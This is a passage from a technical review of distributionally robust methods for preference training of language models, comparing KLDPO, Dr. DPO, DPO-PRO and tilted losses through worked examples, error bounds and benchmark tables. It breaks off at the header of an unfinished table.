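How fast it grows depends on both λ and the constant β in the DPO loss. The unscaled margin, m/β, is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, before multiplication by β. If two pairs have unscaled margins of 5 and −5, their losses differ by exactly 5β. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for GPT-2 and β = 0.01 for the LLaMA models, with temperatures from 1 down to 0.005. The last two columns of the table approximate the implied radius as s²/(2λ²), where s, the standard deviation of the losses, is about β/2 times that of the unscaled margins.

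| Model | β | λ | Weight ratio, margins −5 and 5 | Implied radius, margin s.d. 1 | Implied radius, margin s.d. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.72 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 148 | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA 3B and 8B | 0.01 | 0.005 | 22,026 | 0.5 | 50 |

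A batch of 128 can't reach the values 12.5 and 50, so they indicate only that the weights would be close to the batch limit.

The temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05 produce the same weights as 1 and 0.5 for the same unscaled margins, because β is also ten times smaller. The settings for the 3B and 8B models concentrate the weight far more. At λ = 0.005, a loss gap of 0.05 multiplies the weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the losses in a batch of 128 are roughly normal, the highest is on average a little over a third of a standard deviation above the next. When the unscaled margins have a standard deviation of 10, that gap gives the worst pair more than 30 times the weight of the second worst, so almost the whole update comes from a single pair.

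For small margins at β = 0.01 and λ = 0.005, the weight of a pair is proportional to exp(−m/β), the factor by which training has changed the odds of the rejected answer against the preferred one. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so a change of 0.01 per token shifts the log-ratio of a 500-token answer by 5. Long answers can therefore dominate the weights even if no single token's probability changes much.

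Fixing the temperature λ has an advantage at the start of training. A fixed radius ρ of 0.5 would apply the same strong reweighting even after the first update, when the losses might differ only in the fourth decimal place and the ranking of the pairs is mostly noise. A fixed λ delays the reweighting until the differences are larger, but the amount of protection then depends on the spread of the losses. A program could combine the advantages of a fixed radius and a fixed temperature by solving for λ from ρ but never letting it fall below a floor, as Qi and colleagues do in their method for the constrained problem.

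### Gradients through the weights

The algorithm's last step differentiates Σ q_i l_i with respect to the model's parameters, on which both the losses and the weights depend. The correct gradient of the penalised form treats the weights as constants. The algorithm as written doesn't do this, and the implementation notes for KLDPO don't mention it either. Taken literally, the update therefore passes gradients through the weights, which changes each pair's coefficient from q_i to

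q_i (1 + (l_i − E_q[l])/λ)

where E_q[l] is the weighted average loss. In the four-loss example at λ = 1, the two easiest examples get negative coefficients, −0.048 and −0.043, so gradient descent would try to make the model worse on them.

This happens because raising a low loss moves weight to it from the high losses, which can lower the weighted average. That average, Σ q_i l_i, equals the penalised value plus λ times the implied radius, so differentiating all of it rewards the model for making its losses more equal, even by raising the low ones. When λ is large compared with the spread of the losses, the effect is mild and resembles halving the temperature.

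At the lowest temperature in the paper it is far from mild. Take four pairs with unscaled margins of 3, 1, −1 and −3, β = 0.01 and λ = 0.005:

| Unscaled margin | Weight, the correct coefficient | Coefficient with gradients through the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 0.016 | −0.043 |
| −1 | 0.117 | −0.081 |
| −3 | 0.865 | 1.133 |

The third pair has a negative margin, so training has moved the model towards the rejected answer. The correct gradient would reduce that error, but differentiating through the weights would increase it. One instruction that excludes the weights from differentiation prevents this. The released code may well contain it, but anyone who reimplements KLDPO from the written algorithm needs to add it.

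### What the error bound covers

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the robust parameters estimated from n pairs, θ̂, can be from the parameters θ* that solve the same robust problem with unlimited data. Their theorem covers log-linear policies, which give each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where ψ is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and answer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

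‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ √(8 λ_max² exp(L/λ_min) log(2/δ) / (γ² c² n))

L is an upper bound on the loss, and the dual temperature lies between λ_min and λ_max. The constant γ measures the curvature of the logistic loss, and c measures how well the data cover every direction in the feature space.

With n preference pairs, the squared error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the error shrinks like n^(−1/4). Halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO, whose error shrinks like n^(−1/2).

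The constants in the bound matter more than its rate. The upper limit L on the loss must be at least log 2, the loss of every pair at the start of training, so L = 0.7 is almost the best possible case. If the temperature can be as low as 0.005, then exp(L/λ_min) is e¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, and no dataset could offset a factor of this size. The bound is also inversely proportional to γ, which is at most β²/4, or 0.000025 at β = 0.01. Xu and colleagues correctly point out that exponential constants are typical of KL balls, but at this temperature the theorem offers no practical guarantee.

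The proof also has weak points. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average exponential, but that inequality depends on the square of the range, which would make the factor exp(2L/λ_min). It bounds the error for parameters fixed in advance, then applies the bound to parameters fitted to the same data. This step normally adds a term that grows with d, but the theorem has none. It is also doubtful that a positive λ_min exists. The argument for it is that few pairs share the largest loss, but at the reference model all pairs do. The optimal temperature approaches zero near the reference model, so no positive lower bound holds for every policy in the class.

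The coverage condition must hold for every distribution in the ball, so it becomes more demanding as the radius grows. At ρ = 0.693, the adversary can keep any half of the population and drop the rest, so the feature differences between preferred and rejected answers must cover all d directions within every half. The assumption is described as "moderately restrictive" in the appendix on limitations.

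Even a flawless theorem would apply to a solution with a known radius ρ. Xu and colleagues describe their analysis as valid for any solver that can optimise the robust loss, but the algorithm with a hand-set λ doesn't solve the problem for a given ρ. For log-linear policies, the DPO loss is convex, so full-data training at a fixed λ solves the constrained problem at some radius, but that radius is known only after training and changes with the sample. This correspondence between λ and a radius doesn't hold for a neural network trained on batches.

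Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, claim a sharper bound on the squared error, of order d/n up to logarithmic factors, for both their own method and KLDPO. The error would then shrink like n^(−1/2), as it does for ordinary DPO, which would answer a question that Xu and colleagues left open. Sahu and Wells also give a slower bound, of order √(d/n) on the squared error, which includes the dependence on d that is missing from the KLDPO theorem. Their method replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss and so avoids the exponential factor hidden in γ, which is separate from the factor exp(L/λ_min) that comes from the KL ball. Both bounds still assume log-linear policies and good coverage, and neither concerns training with a temperature chosen by hand.

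### Tests with shifted preferences

Whether the algorithm works in practice is an empirical question. The cleanest of the three experiments that Xu and colleagues ran uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They first trained a classifier to score texts for five emotions and used its scores, which lie between 0 and 1, as rewards. A second GPT-2 then completed short prompts taken from the first four tokens of each text, with two completions per prompt. The preference labels came from a mixture of two rewards:

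r = α · anger + (1 − α) · fear

The training labels used α = 0.1, so they mostly favoured fear. The test measured the trained models' average reward at values of α from 0 to 1. (A second version multiplied powers of the two scores instead of adding them.) DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture, but its reward fell considerably as the test mixture moved towards anger. KLDPO's reward, with λ at 0.5, 0.75 and 1, stayed roughly level and was higher than DPO's under the shift.

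This is a real test of preference shift, and we can calculate the radius it requires. The main text describes the labels as draws from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one completion wins is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. The prompts and completions don't change, so the divergence comes only from the labels. It is largest when one completion has all the anger and the other all the fear. The angry completion then wins 31% of the time in training and 73% of the time at α = 1, for a divergence of 0.37. The average over all pairs can't be higher, so a radius of 0.37, which is well within the limit for a batch of 32, covers the entire shift from α = 0.1 to α = 1.

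However, an appendix describes the labels as following directly from the mixed score. If the higher-scoring completion always won, some labels at α = 1 would never occur in training, and no finite radius would cover the shift. The adversary could still give more weight to pairs that the anger and fear scores rank the same way, but it couldn't create pairs whose label follows the anger score when the fear score favours the other completion.

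The curves could also be level simply because KLDPO moved the model less from its starting point, so that it gained less on fear and lost less on anger. The plots compare KLDPO with DPO at a single β, and don't show the model before preference training or DPO with a larger β. Either comparison would help to distinguish robustness to a change in preferences from the model simply changing less in training.

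The second experiment used LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that gives 19 scores for qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt in the HelpSteer2 dataset, labelled them by the average of two scores, and tested the trained models on five scores. They did this for three pairs of training scores. For the first pair (truthfulness and complexity), none of the five test scores was used in training. KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores in all three cases.

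In a further test, Xu and colleagues trained on equal mixtures of two scores and varied the mixture afterwards. KLDPO and the related method WDPO were both more robust than DPO for two of the three mixtures. For the third, a mixture of helpfulness and coherence, they single out only WDPO. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move between examples and how far, so its adversary can alter the examples as well as reweight them. In practice, WDPO adds a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to its input.

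These results are a weaker test of preference shift, because the same reward model produces both the training labels and the test scores, and good answers tend to score well on several qualities at once. The across-the-board wins are also a little suspicious. A robust method usually does somewhat worse on the original preferences in order to do better on shifted ones. If it improves on everything, that may be because the methods differ in how far or how fast they train.

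### The leaderboard results

The third experiment used larger models and a different kind of test. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, Xu and colleagues generated ten answers and paired those with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores. They trained LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on these pairs, then tested them on six benchmarks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required format. MATH covers competition mathematics, GPQA covers difficult science questions, and MUSR tests reasoning about long stories. BBH contains hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects.

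| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO (2 epochs) | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1B, KLDPO, λ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, λ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
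| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, λ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 8B, KLDPO, λ = 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The gains on IFEval are large for all three models. For the 8B model at λ = 0.01, the IFEval score rises from 0.62 to 0.75, but the MUSR score falls from 0.44 to 0.36. Most of that drop comes from two of MUSR's three parts, which test where characters believe objects are (0.40 to 0.26) and how to assign people to teams (0.35 to 0.28). The 1B model also loses a little on GPQA and MUSR. Many of the other differences are 0.01 or 0.02, which is within sampling error for a benchmark of several hundred questions.

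The table has no scores for the models before preference training, so it's impossible to tell whether KLDPO improved their mathematics or just did less damage than DPO. The 8B model trained with DPO scores 0.03 on MATH, below the 0.08 of the 1B model trained the same way, though a larger model would normally score higher. On the algebra part, it gets 4% right, compared with 44% for KLDPO at λ = 0.01. DPO may have damaged the 8B model's mathematical ability, or merely its tendency to give answers in a form that the scoring program accepts.

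These benchmarks have correct answers or explicit rules, so they don't test a change in preferences. Xu and colleagues call them "distinct reward objectives", but a drop in MATH after training on helpfulness ratings looks more like lost ability than a conflict between groups of users. The results are still useful evidence about side effects. For the 1B model, DPO's IFEval score was 0.48 whether training stopped after 2, 4 or 6 epochs, so the choice of stopping point doesn't explain that score.

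The strongest results come from the two larger models at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.005, where the weights are most extreme and the batch approximation is least accurate, so these results are hard to attribute to the KL ball. Training mostly on the highest-loss pair in each batch could still be a good method, but it would need to be compared with simple rules such as averaging the few highest losses.

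### Other ways to constrain the adversary

Other papers from 2025 avoid the hand-set temperature by changing the set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) mainly uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The worst case then moves a share ρ of the probability from the lowest losses to the highest one. With ρ = 0.25, the equally weighted losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 get new weights of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, for an expected loss of 2.25.

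Their algorithm computes these weights for each batch at a fixed radius ρ, which the user sets directly, then multiplies each pair's gradient by its weight. It treats the weights as constants when computing gradients. For linear reward models, they prove that reaching an error of order ε takes about 1/ε² steps with batches of about 1/ε² pairs. The proof relies on a batch bias of order √(log k / k) for batches of k pairs.

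That bound seems to need an extra assumption. The exact worst case always puts a share ρ of the weight on the highest loss in the population. If one pair in 10 million has that loss, only about one batch of 10,000 in a thousand contains it, so the average batch objective misses nearly all of its contribution. If the pair becomes rarer as the batch grows, the bias stays almost constant while the bound goes to zero. Using total variation therefore removes the temperature, but rare pairs that the model handles badly are still a problem.

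Mandal and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested them on HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. They report better average accuracy for their robust reward models, with marked gains on reasoning, and similar improvements for robust DPO. They mainly study changes in prompts, so their tests complement the emotion experiment, which changes the preferences but not the prompts.

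Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, restrict the adversary much further. In their method, DPO-PRO, every pair keeps its weight, and the adversary can change only the probability that one answer beats the other. Suppose that q is the estimated probability that the first answer wins, for example the share of annotators who chose it. A chi-squared ball of radius ρ allows any probability p with

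(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

The worst case moves p against the model's current preference by √(ρ q(1 − q)), stopping at 0 or 1. If q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.04, the adversary can lower the first answer's chance of winning to 0.72. For a model that favours the first answer by a margin of 2, the expected loss rises from 0.527 to 0.687. Unless p reaches 0 or 1, the increase equals √(ρ q(1 − q)) times the absolute margin, so the method penalises confident rankings on pairs where the annotators disagree.

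The worst case has an exact formula for each pair, so batch size introduces no bias. By Danskin's theorem, which plays the same role as the envelope theorem, the correct gradient treats p as a constant. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the heuristics in earlier robust versions of DPO. They also argue that reweighting whole examples is too conservative, because it lets the adversary emphasise very unlikely prompts. The criticism of heuristics applies directly to KLDPO. Whether reweighting is too conservative depends on its purpose. If the unlikely prompts come from a neglected group of users, the reason for using a KL ball is to give those prompts more weight, which DPO-PRO can't do.

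DPO-PRO also needs more information than a single label per pair. When q is exactly 0 or 1, the adversary cannot change it, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO unless the user first softens the labels to values such as 0.95 and 0.05. Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by adding label noise to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 pairs, and report that it handled the noise better than DPO and earlier robust methods.

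Sahu and Wells's DRO-REBEL is the most direct follow-up to KLDPO. The current model generates two answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. DRO-REBEL then fits the change in the answers' relative log-probability to the difference in their scores, using a robust squared loss. Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM experiments and report that DRO-REBEL outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods. However, it trains on fresh answers and uses the size of each reward difference, whereas KLDPO trains on a fixed set of pairs labelled only with which answer won. This extra information could explain the better results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of KLDPO's performance depends on its reweighting, or whether choosing λ from a radius would improve it.

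## Hard examples and wrong labels call for opposite weights

A classifier that relies on the background in Waterbirds will call almost every bird on land a landbird. Suppose it gives "waterbird" a probability of 5% on all such images. A correctly labelled waterbird on land then has a loss of −log 0.05, or 3.00, and a mislabelled landbird on land has the same loss. Exponential weights depend only on the losses, so both images get the same weight, although training should emphasise the first and ignore the second.

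The mistakes could easily outnumber the real cases. Waterbirds has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land. If annotators had mislabelled 2% of the landbird images as waterbirds, there would be 70 wrong labels among 126 images labelled as waterbirds on land. At any temperature, 56% of the weight on these 126 images would go to wrong labels.

Changing the temperature or divergence does not help distinguish hard examples from wrong labels, because the weights still depend only on the losses. Two datasets can have identical losses even if the high losses come from rare valid examples in one and labelling errors in the other, and both datasets would then receive the same weights.

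The losses of real waterbirds and mislabelled examples may separate during training, because real waterbirds share features that a network can learn, while it has to memorise random errors one by one. Under worst-case weights this separation does harm, because as the losses of the real waterbirds fall, the mislabelled examples keep their high losses and take a growing share of the weight.

In preference training, swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes the margin from m to −m and raises the loss by exactly m. Suppose a model ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 2, but annotators flipped one label in ten. At λ = 1, worst-case weights give each flipped pair 7.39 times the weight of a correct one, so the flipped pairs get 45% of the total weight.

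### Best-case weights

The KL ball also contains a distribution that favours low losses. To find it, replace the adversary with an ally who minimises Σ q_i l_i within the same radius. This is the same as maximising Σ q_i (−l_i), so the derivation of the worst case carries over with −l_i in place of l_i. The solution is the best-case weights,

q_i = exp(−l_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(−l_j/λ)

and the lowest expected loss in the ball is

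max over λ ≥ 0 of {−λ log((1/n) Σ exp(−l_i/λ)) − λρ}

For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 at λ = 1, the best-case weights are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, which are the worst-case weights in reverse order. Their divergence is again 0.439. The first term of the formula is 0.946, and subtracting 0.439 gives an expected loss of 0.507. Within this radius, reweighting can therefore produce any expected loss from 0.507 to 2.493. (The two limits are equally far from the average of 1.5 only because these four losses are evenly spaced.)

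In the preference example, best-case weights at λ = 1 cut the flipped pairs' share of the weight from 10% to 1.5%. They would do the same to any valid pairs that the model ranked wrongly by the same margin.

Training on the best case minimises over both the parameters and the weights, and the result can depend on where training starts. Suppose a model must summarise the numbers 0 and 4 by a single value θ, with squared error as the loss. The average loss has one minimum, at θ = 2. The penalised best case at λ = 1 has two minima, one near 0 and one near 4, and at each minimum the number farther from θ gets almost no weight. The example that the model fits first therefore keeps almost all the weight, whether or not it is valid.

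A negative tilt t in the tilted loss gives best-case weights with λ = 1/|t|. Li and colleagues (2023) prove that a positive tilt keeps a strongly convex loss strongly convex, but they need an extra assumption about saddle points to analyse negative tilts.

### Dr. DPO maximises a likelihood

Wu and colleagues designed Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO, for preference data with flipped labels. It minimises

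−β′ log((1/n) Σ exp(h_i/β′))

where h_i is the log-likelihood of pair i, the logarithm of the model's probability that the preferred answer wins. The DPO loss is l_i = −h_i, so this objective is the penalised best case with λ = β′. It gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. KLDPO multiplies the same pairs by exp(l_i/λ) instead of exp(−l_i/λ), yet both methods have "distributionally robust" in their descriptions.

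The reversal happens at the start of the derivation. Wu and colleagues define distributionally robust optimisation correctly, with a maximum over expected losses, but then replace the loss with h. Because h is a log-likelihood, maximising its expectation finds the distribution on which the model does best instead of the one on which it does worst. A minimax version would choose the distribution that minimises the expected h.

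The example from Wu and colleagues has one clean pair with h = −0.1 and one flipped pair with h = −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the weights relative to uniform are about 2.0 for the clean pair and 0.0 for the flipped pair. This is a sensible way to treat a flipped label, but Wu and colleagues also call these weights "a worst-case distribution". They lower the average loss to 0.1, from 0.55 under uniform weights. The worst-case weights at the same temperature are about 0.0 for the clean pair and 2.0 for the flipped pair, which raises the average loss to 1.0.

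An appendix defends the terminology on the grounds that the quantity to maximise, traditionally a loss, varies between applications. That definition is too loose to be useful, because the minimax guarantee depends on maximising the loss. Wu and colleagues apply the same reading to DPO, where a language model is trained for high reward while staying close to its reference model. There too, the optimisation finds a favourable distribution rather than an adversarial one.

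They also state a theorem that would provide the missing guarantee. It says that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the expected loss under a distribution in the ball, such as an ideal one without flipped labels. The four losses contradict this. At β′ = 1 the Dr. DPO loss is 0.946, but the uniform distribution, which lies in every ball, has an expected loss of 1.5. The proof drops the minus sign in front of the logarithm halfway through. With the sign restored, and with a term for the radius that the proof also omits, the inequality becomes

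E_Q[l] ≥ (Dr. DPO loss) − β′ρ

for every Q in the ball. This is a lower bound, so a low Dr. DPO loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on the clean pairs.

### Why random flips do little harm

Dr. DPO has a better justification at its default setting, β′ = 1. There exp(h_i) is simply the model's probability for the recorded label, so the method maximises the average of these probabilities. Let A be the average when every label is correct. If each label flips independently with probability ε, a flip turns a probability p into 1 − p, and the expected average becomes

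(1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)A

As long as ε is below one half, this rises with A, so the same model maximises the average with and without flips. With unlimited data, random flips therefore leave the optimum unchanged. In ordinary DPO, they add ε times the margin to each correctly labelled pair's expected loss, which penalises confident correct rankings. (The argument for Dr. DPO holds only approximately when training uses batches.)

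This protection can also erase a sincere minority preference. If 30% of annotators sincerely prefer the answer that the other 70% reject, the recorded labels look exactly like unanimous preferences with 30% of the labels flipped. The best fit under ordinary DPO gives the majority's answer a 70% chance of winning. Under Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, training maximises the average probability that the model gives the recorded labels. That average is 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is the model's probability for the majority's answer, so training pushes p towards 100%.

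The same effect appears in each pair's gradient. The DPO gradient already multiplies each pair by 1 − p, where p is now the model's probability that the pair's preferred answer wins. The table shows this factor multiplied by the unnormalised exponential weights at λ = 1.

| Margin | DPO | With worst-case weights | With best-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 54.6 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 7.39 | 0.105 |
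| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Best-case weights cancel DPO's emphasis on mistakes. At temperature λ = 1, a pair that the model ranks confidently wrong has as little influence as one it ranks confidently right, and pairs with a margin of zero have the most. At other temperatures, influence peaks at a margin of log(1/λ), so a temperature below 1 favours pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

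Wu and colleagues describe the two factors separately, saying that DPO's factor amplifies mismatched pairs and the new weight reduces the influence of incorrect ones. But a pair with a flipped label and a correctly labelled pair that the model ranks wrongly can have the same margin, in which case each factor has the same value for both pairs.

### Tests with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with preference labels. They swapped the two answers in up to 40% of the training pairs. All the Dr. DPO results below use β′ = 1. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the trained model ranks the preferred answer higher. The comparison includes rDPO, an earlier method that corrects the DPO loss using an estimate of the flip rate.

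| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO is the most accurate in every row, but most of its advantage exists before any labels are flipped. As the flip rate rises from 0% to 40%, DPO loses 8.4 points and Dr. DPO loses 7.4, so the added flips account for only about one point of the final gap. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial advantage to wrong labels in the original dataset, which is plausible because rDPO also beats DPO at 0%. The advantage could also come from Dr. DPO's different emphasis on undecided pairs, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

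They also asked GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. When they repeated the test at a temperature of 0.7, Dr. DPO's win rate also rose, from 53.6% to 56.7%. These improvements are strange, because flipping labels removes information about preferences. Random variation or a side effect on the style of the answers seems a more likely explanation than greater robustness. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96, compared with 8.32 for DPO, so it did not win by moving further from that model.

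The averaging argument predicts success when labels are flipped at random. These experiments don't include a harder test, which would replace the random flips with labels from a group of people who consistently disagree with the majority, then measure how well the model serves that group.

### A separate temperature for each prompt

Dr. DPO uses one temperature for the whole dataset. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adapts Dr. DPO to models that train on their own answers to unlabelled questions. The model answers each question 32 times, and its most common answer becomes the label, though in practice the method also weights the answers by how much recent training has raised their probability. The method then pairs answers that match the label with answers that don't.

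The new method, PC-Dr.DPO, normalises the best-case weights within each question and sets the temperature λ to twice the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If half the answers agree, λ is 1, and if nearly all agree, λ is close to 2. A weaker majority lowers the temperature, which moves weight towards pairs the model already ranks correctly. These pairs have small gradients, so the method tends to make smaller updates on questions with divided votes.

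Reweighting within a question cannot separate right labels from wrong ones when there are only two possible answers, because all the pairs for that question share one label. If that label is wrong, every pair is wrong, and the method can only reduce the size of the update. The reference is the model from the previous training step, so all margins start at zero and the reweighting has no effect on the first update of each step.

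The paper compares PC-Dr.DPO with three other methods for training on unlabelled questions, but not with ordinary Dr. DPO. Across five models and six benchmarks, it reports that PC-Dr.DPO matches or beats the strongest of the three in 24 of 30 settings, counting 18 wins, four ties and two settings in which every method collapsed. Replacing the adaptive temperature with a constant one lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, and from 73.3% to 72.3% on the larger MATH500. Adapting the temperature may therefore have only a small effect.

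The majority of a model's sampled answers can be wrong by chance, and more samples reduce that risk. But the model's most likely answer can also be wrong, and the paper calls this bias "generally unidentifiable" without outside supervision. In that case, more samples make the wrong label more stable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the correct one 30% of the time. By the paper's bound, the majority is wrong at least 92% of the time with 32 answers and at least 99% of the time with 64.

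The two collapses happened on AIME25, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The paper traces one, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that began at 0.8% accuracy. Its majority labels were almost all wrong, but its answers agreed more and more as training continued, until nearly all were the same and accuracy reached zero. PC-Dr.DPO treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so it raised the temperature as the model became more consistently wrong.

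### Experiments with both signs of the tilt

Li and colleagues (2020) tested best-case and worst-case weights on different problems. For noisy data they fixed t = −2, which gives best-case weights with λ = 0.5. One task was to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds from training data in which some targets had been replaced with random numbers. The table gives the root mean square error on clean test data.

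| Training targets replaced | Average loss | Best-case weights | Average loss on clean targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.87 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 2.83 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 80% | 4.74 | 1.68 | 1.04 |

At 40% noise, best-case weights do almost as well as removing the bad targets by hand. They still help at 80%, because the random targets have no relation to the compounds, so a model can fit only the clean minority consistently. This advantage can disappear when the noise is structured, as in a synthetic test at 80% noise where the tilted model fitted the noise.

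The gains were smaller in image classification. On CIFAR-10 with random labels for 40% of the training images, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 76.8%, while training on only the clean images reached 82.0%. With 20% random labels, a loss function designed for noisy labels reached 80.5%, slightly better than the 79.5% with best-case weights.

Positive tilts helped when the high losses came from valid data. With t = 100, a network trained on very unequal numbers of handwritten fours and nines performed about as well as specialised methods for unbalanced classes. Li and colleagues also compressed the records of a more educated and a less educated group into a few variables. The two groups' losses were almost equal at t = 200, while t = 10 narrowed the gap less.

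These results support both kinds of weights, but in each case the experimenters knew where the high losses came from and chose the sign of the tilt to match. Li and colleagues (2023) advise using a negative tilt to suppress outliers, or a positive tilt if those points are important to estimate, which the person training the model has to judge.

### Choosing the strength of a negative tilt

Once the sign is settled, the data can help to choose the temperature. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, prove a bound on the difference between a model's expected loss on clean data and its tilted loss on contaminated training data. They then choose the tilt that minimises the bound in the limit of unlimited data. If the average squared loss is at most 1 on both clean and contaminated data, the quantity to minimise becomes

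1/λ + Vλ exp(1/λ)

where V is the total absolute difference between the two distributions. (If 10% of the training data are outliers that never occur in clean data, V = 0.2.) The first term is the cost of ignoring valid high losses, and it rises as the temperature falls. The second is the cost of contamination, which falls at first as the temperature drops but grows exponentially at very low temperatures.

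The best temperature in this example is about 7.1 with 1% contamination, 2.4 with 10%, and 1.6 with 30%. By 10% contamination the bound is uninformative, because it is 1.14 and the expected loss on clean data cannot exceed 1. The temperature that minimises a loose bound can still be a reasonable choice, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

Aminian and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on 1,000 samples. When normally distributed outliers made up 35% of the training data, the expected loss on clean data was 0.30 for average-loss training, 0.20 with the calculated tilt and 0.16 with the best tilt from a grid search. The calculated tilt did not steadily strengthen as contamination increased. Its temperature was about 0.2 at 17.6% outliers and 0.5 at 52.5%, and a higher temperature means a weaker tilt. With very heavy-tailed outliers, the loss from average-loss training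 never exceeded 0.03, so there was little to improve.

The calculation requires the distance between the clean and contaminated distributions, and bounds on the loss under each. Contaminated data alone are not enough to determine these. Aminian and colleagues call their choice of tilt data-driven, but it first needs a clean sample or a good estimate of the contamination.

Their theory still gives a good reason to use best-case weights on very noisy data. For unbounded losses, the distance V does not limit how much contamination can change the average loss, because a single outlier's loss can be arbitrarily large. With a negative tilt, each term exp(−l_i/λ) lies between 0 and 1, so one outlier has a limited effect.

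### Protecting rare examples from wrong labels

Real datasets often contain both rare groups and wrong labels. Li and colleagues studied this combination using a version of HIV-1, a two-class biological dataset, in which the common class had 20 times as many examples as the rare one. They tested this version with its original labels and again after randomly reshuffling 30% of the training labels, which makes roughly 29% of the "rare" labels wrong.

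| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Overall, clean labels | Rare class, noisy labels | Overall, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.503 | 0.888 | 0.240 | 0.831 |
| Worst-case baseline | 0.622 | 0.906 | 0.051 | 0.792 |
| Loss designed for noisy labels | 0.503 | 0.888 | 0.324 | 0.849 |
| Two-level tilt | 0.836 | 0.921 | 0.778 | 0.900 |

The worst-case baseline is a method by Namkoong and Duchi that uses a different divergence. It raises accuracy on the rare class from 50% to 62% when the labels are clean, but lowers it from 24% to 5% when they are noisy. The loss designed for noisy labels has no effect on clean data and recovers only part of the accuracy lost to noise.

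The two-level tilt does much better because it uses best-case weights within each class and worst-case weights between classes. It first combines the losses in class c, which has n_c examples:

R_c = −λ₁ log((1/n_c) Σ exp(−l_i/λ₁))

It then combines the classes:

λ₂ log(Σ_c (n_c/n) exp(R_c/λ₂))

In this test λ₁ was 0.5 and λ₂ was 0.02. An example gets less weight if its loss is unusually high for its class, while a class gets more weight if its losses are high throughout.

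Suppose a common class has nine easy examples with a loss of 0.1 and one mislabelled example with a loss of 4, and a rare class has two valid examples with a loss of 2. With all temperatures at 1, the weights are as follows:

| Method | Nine easy examples | One wrong label | Two rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
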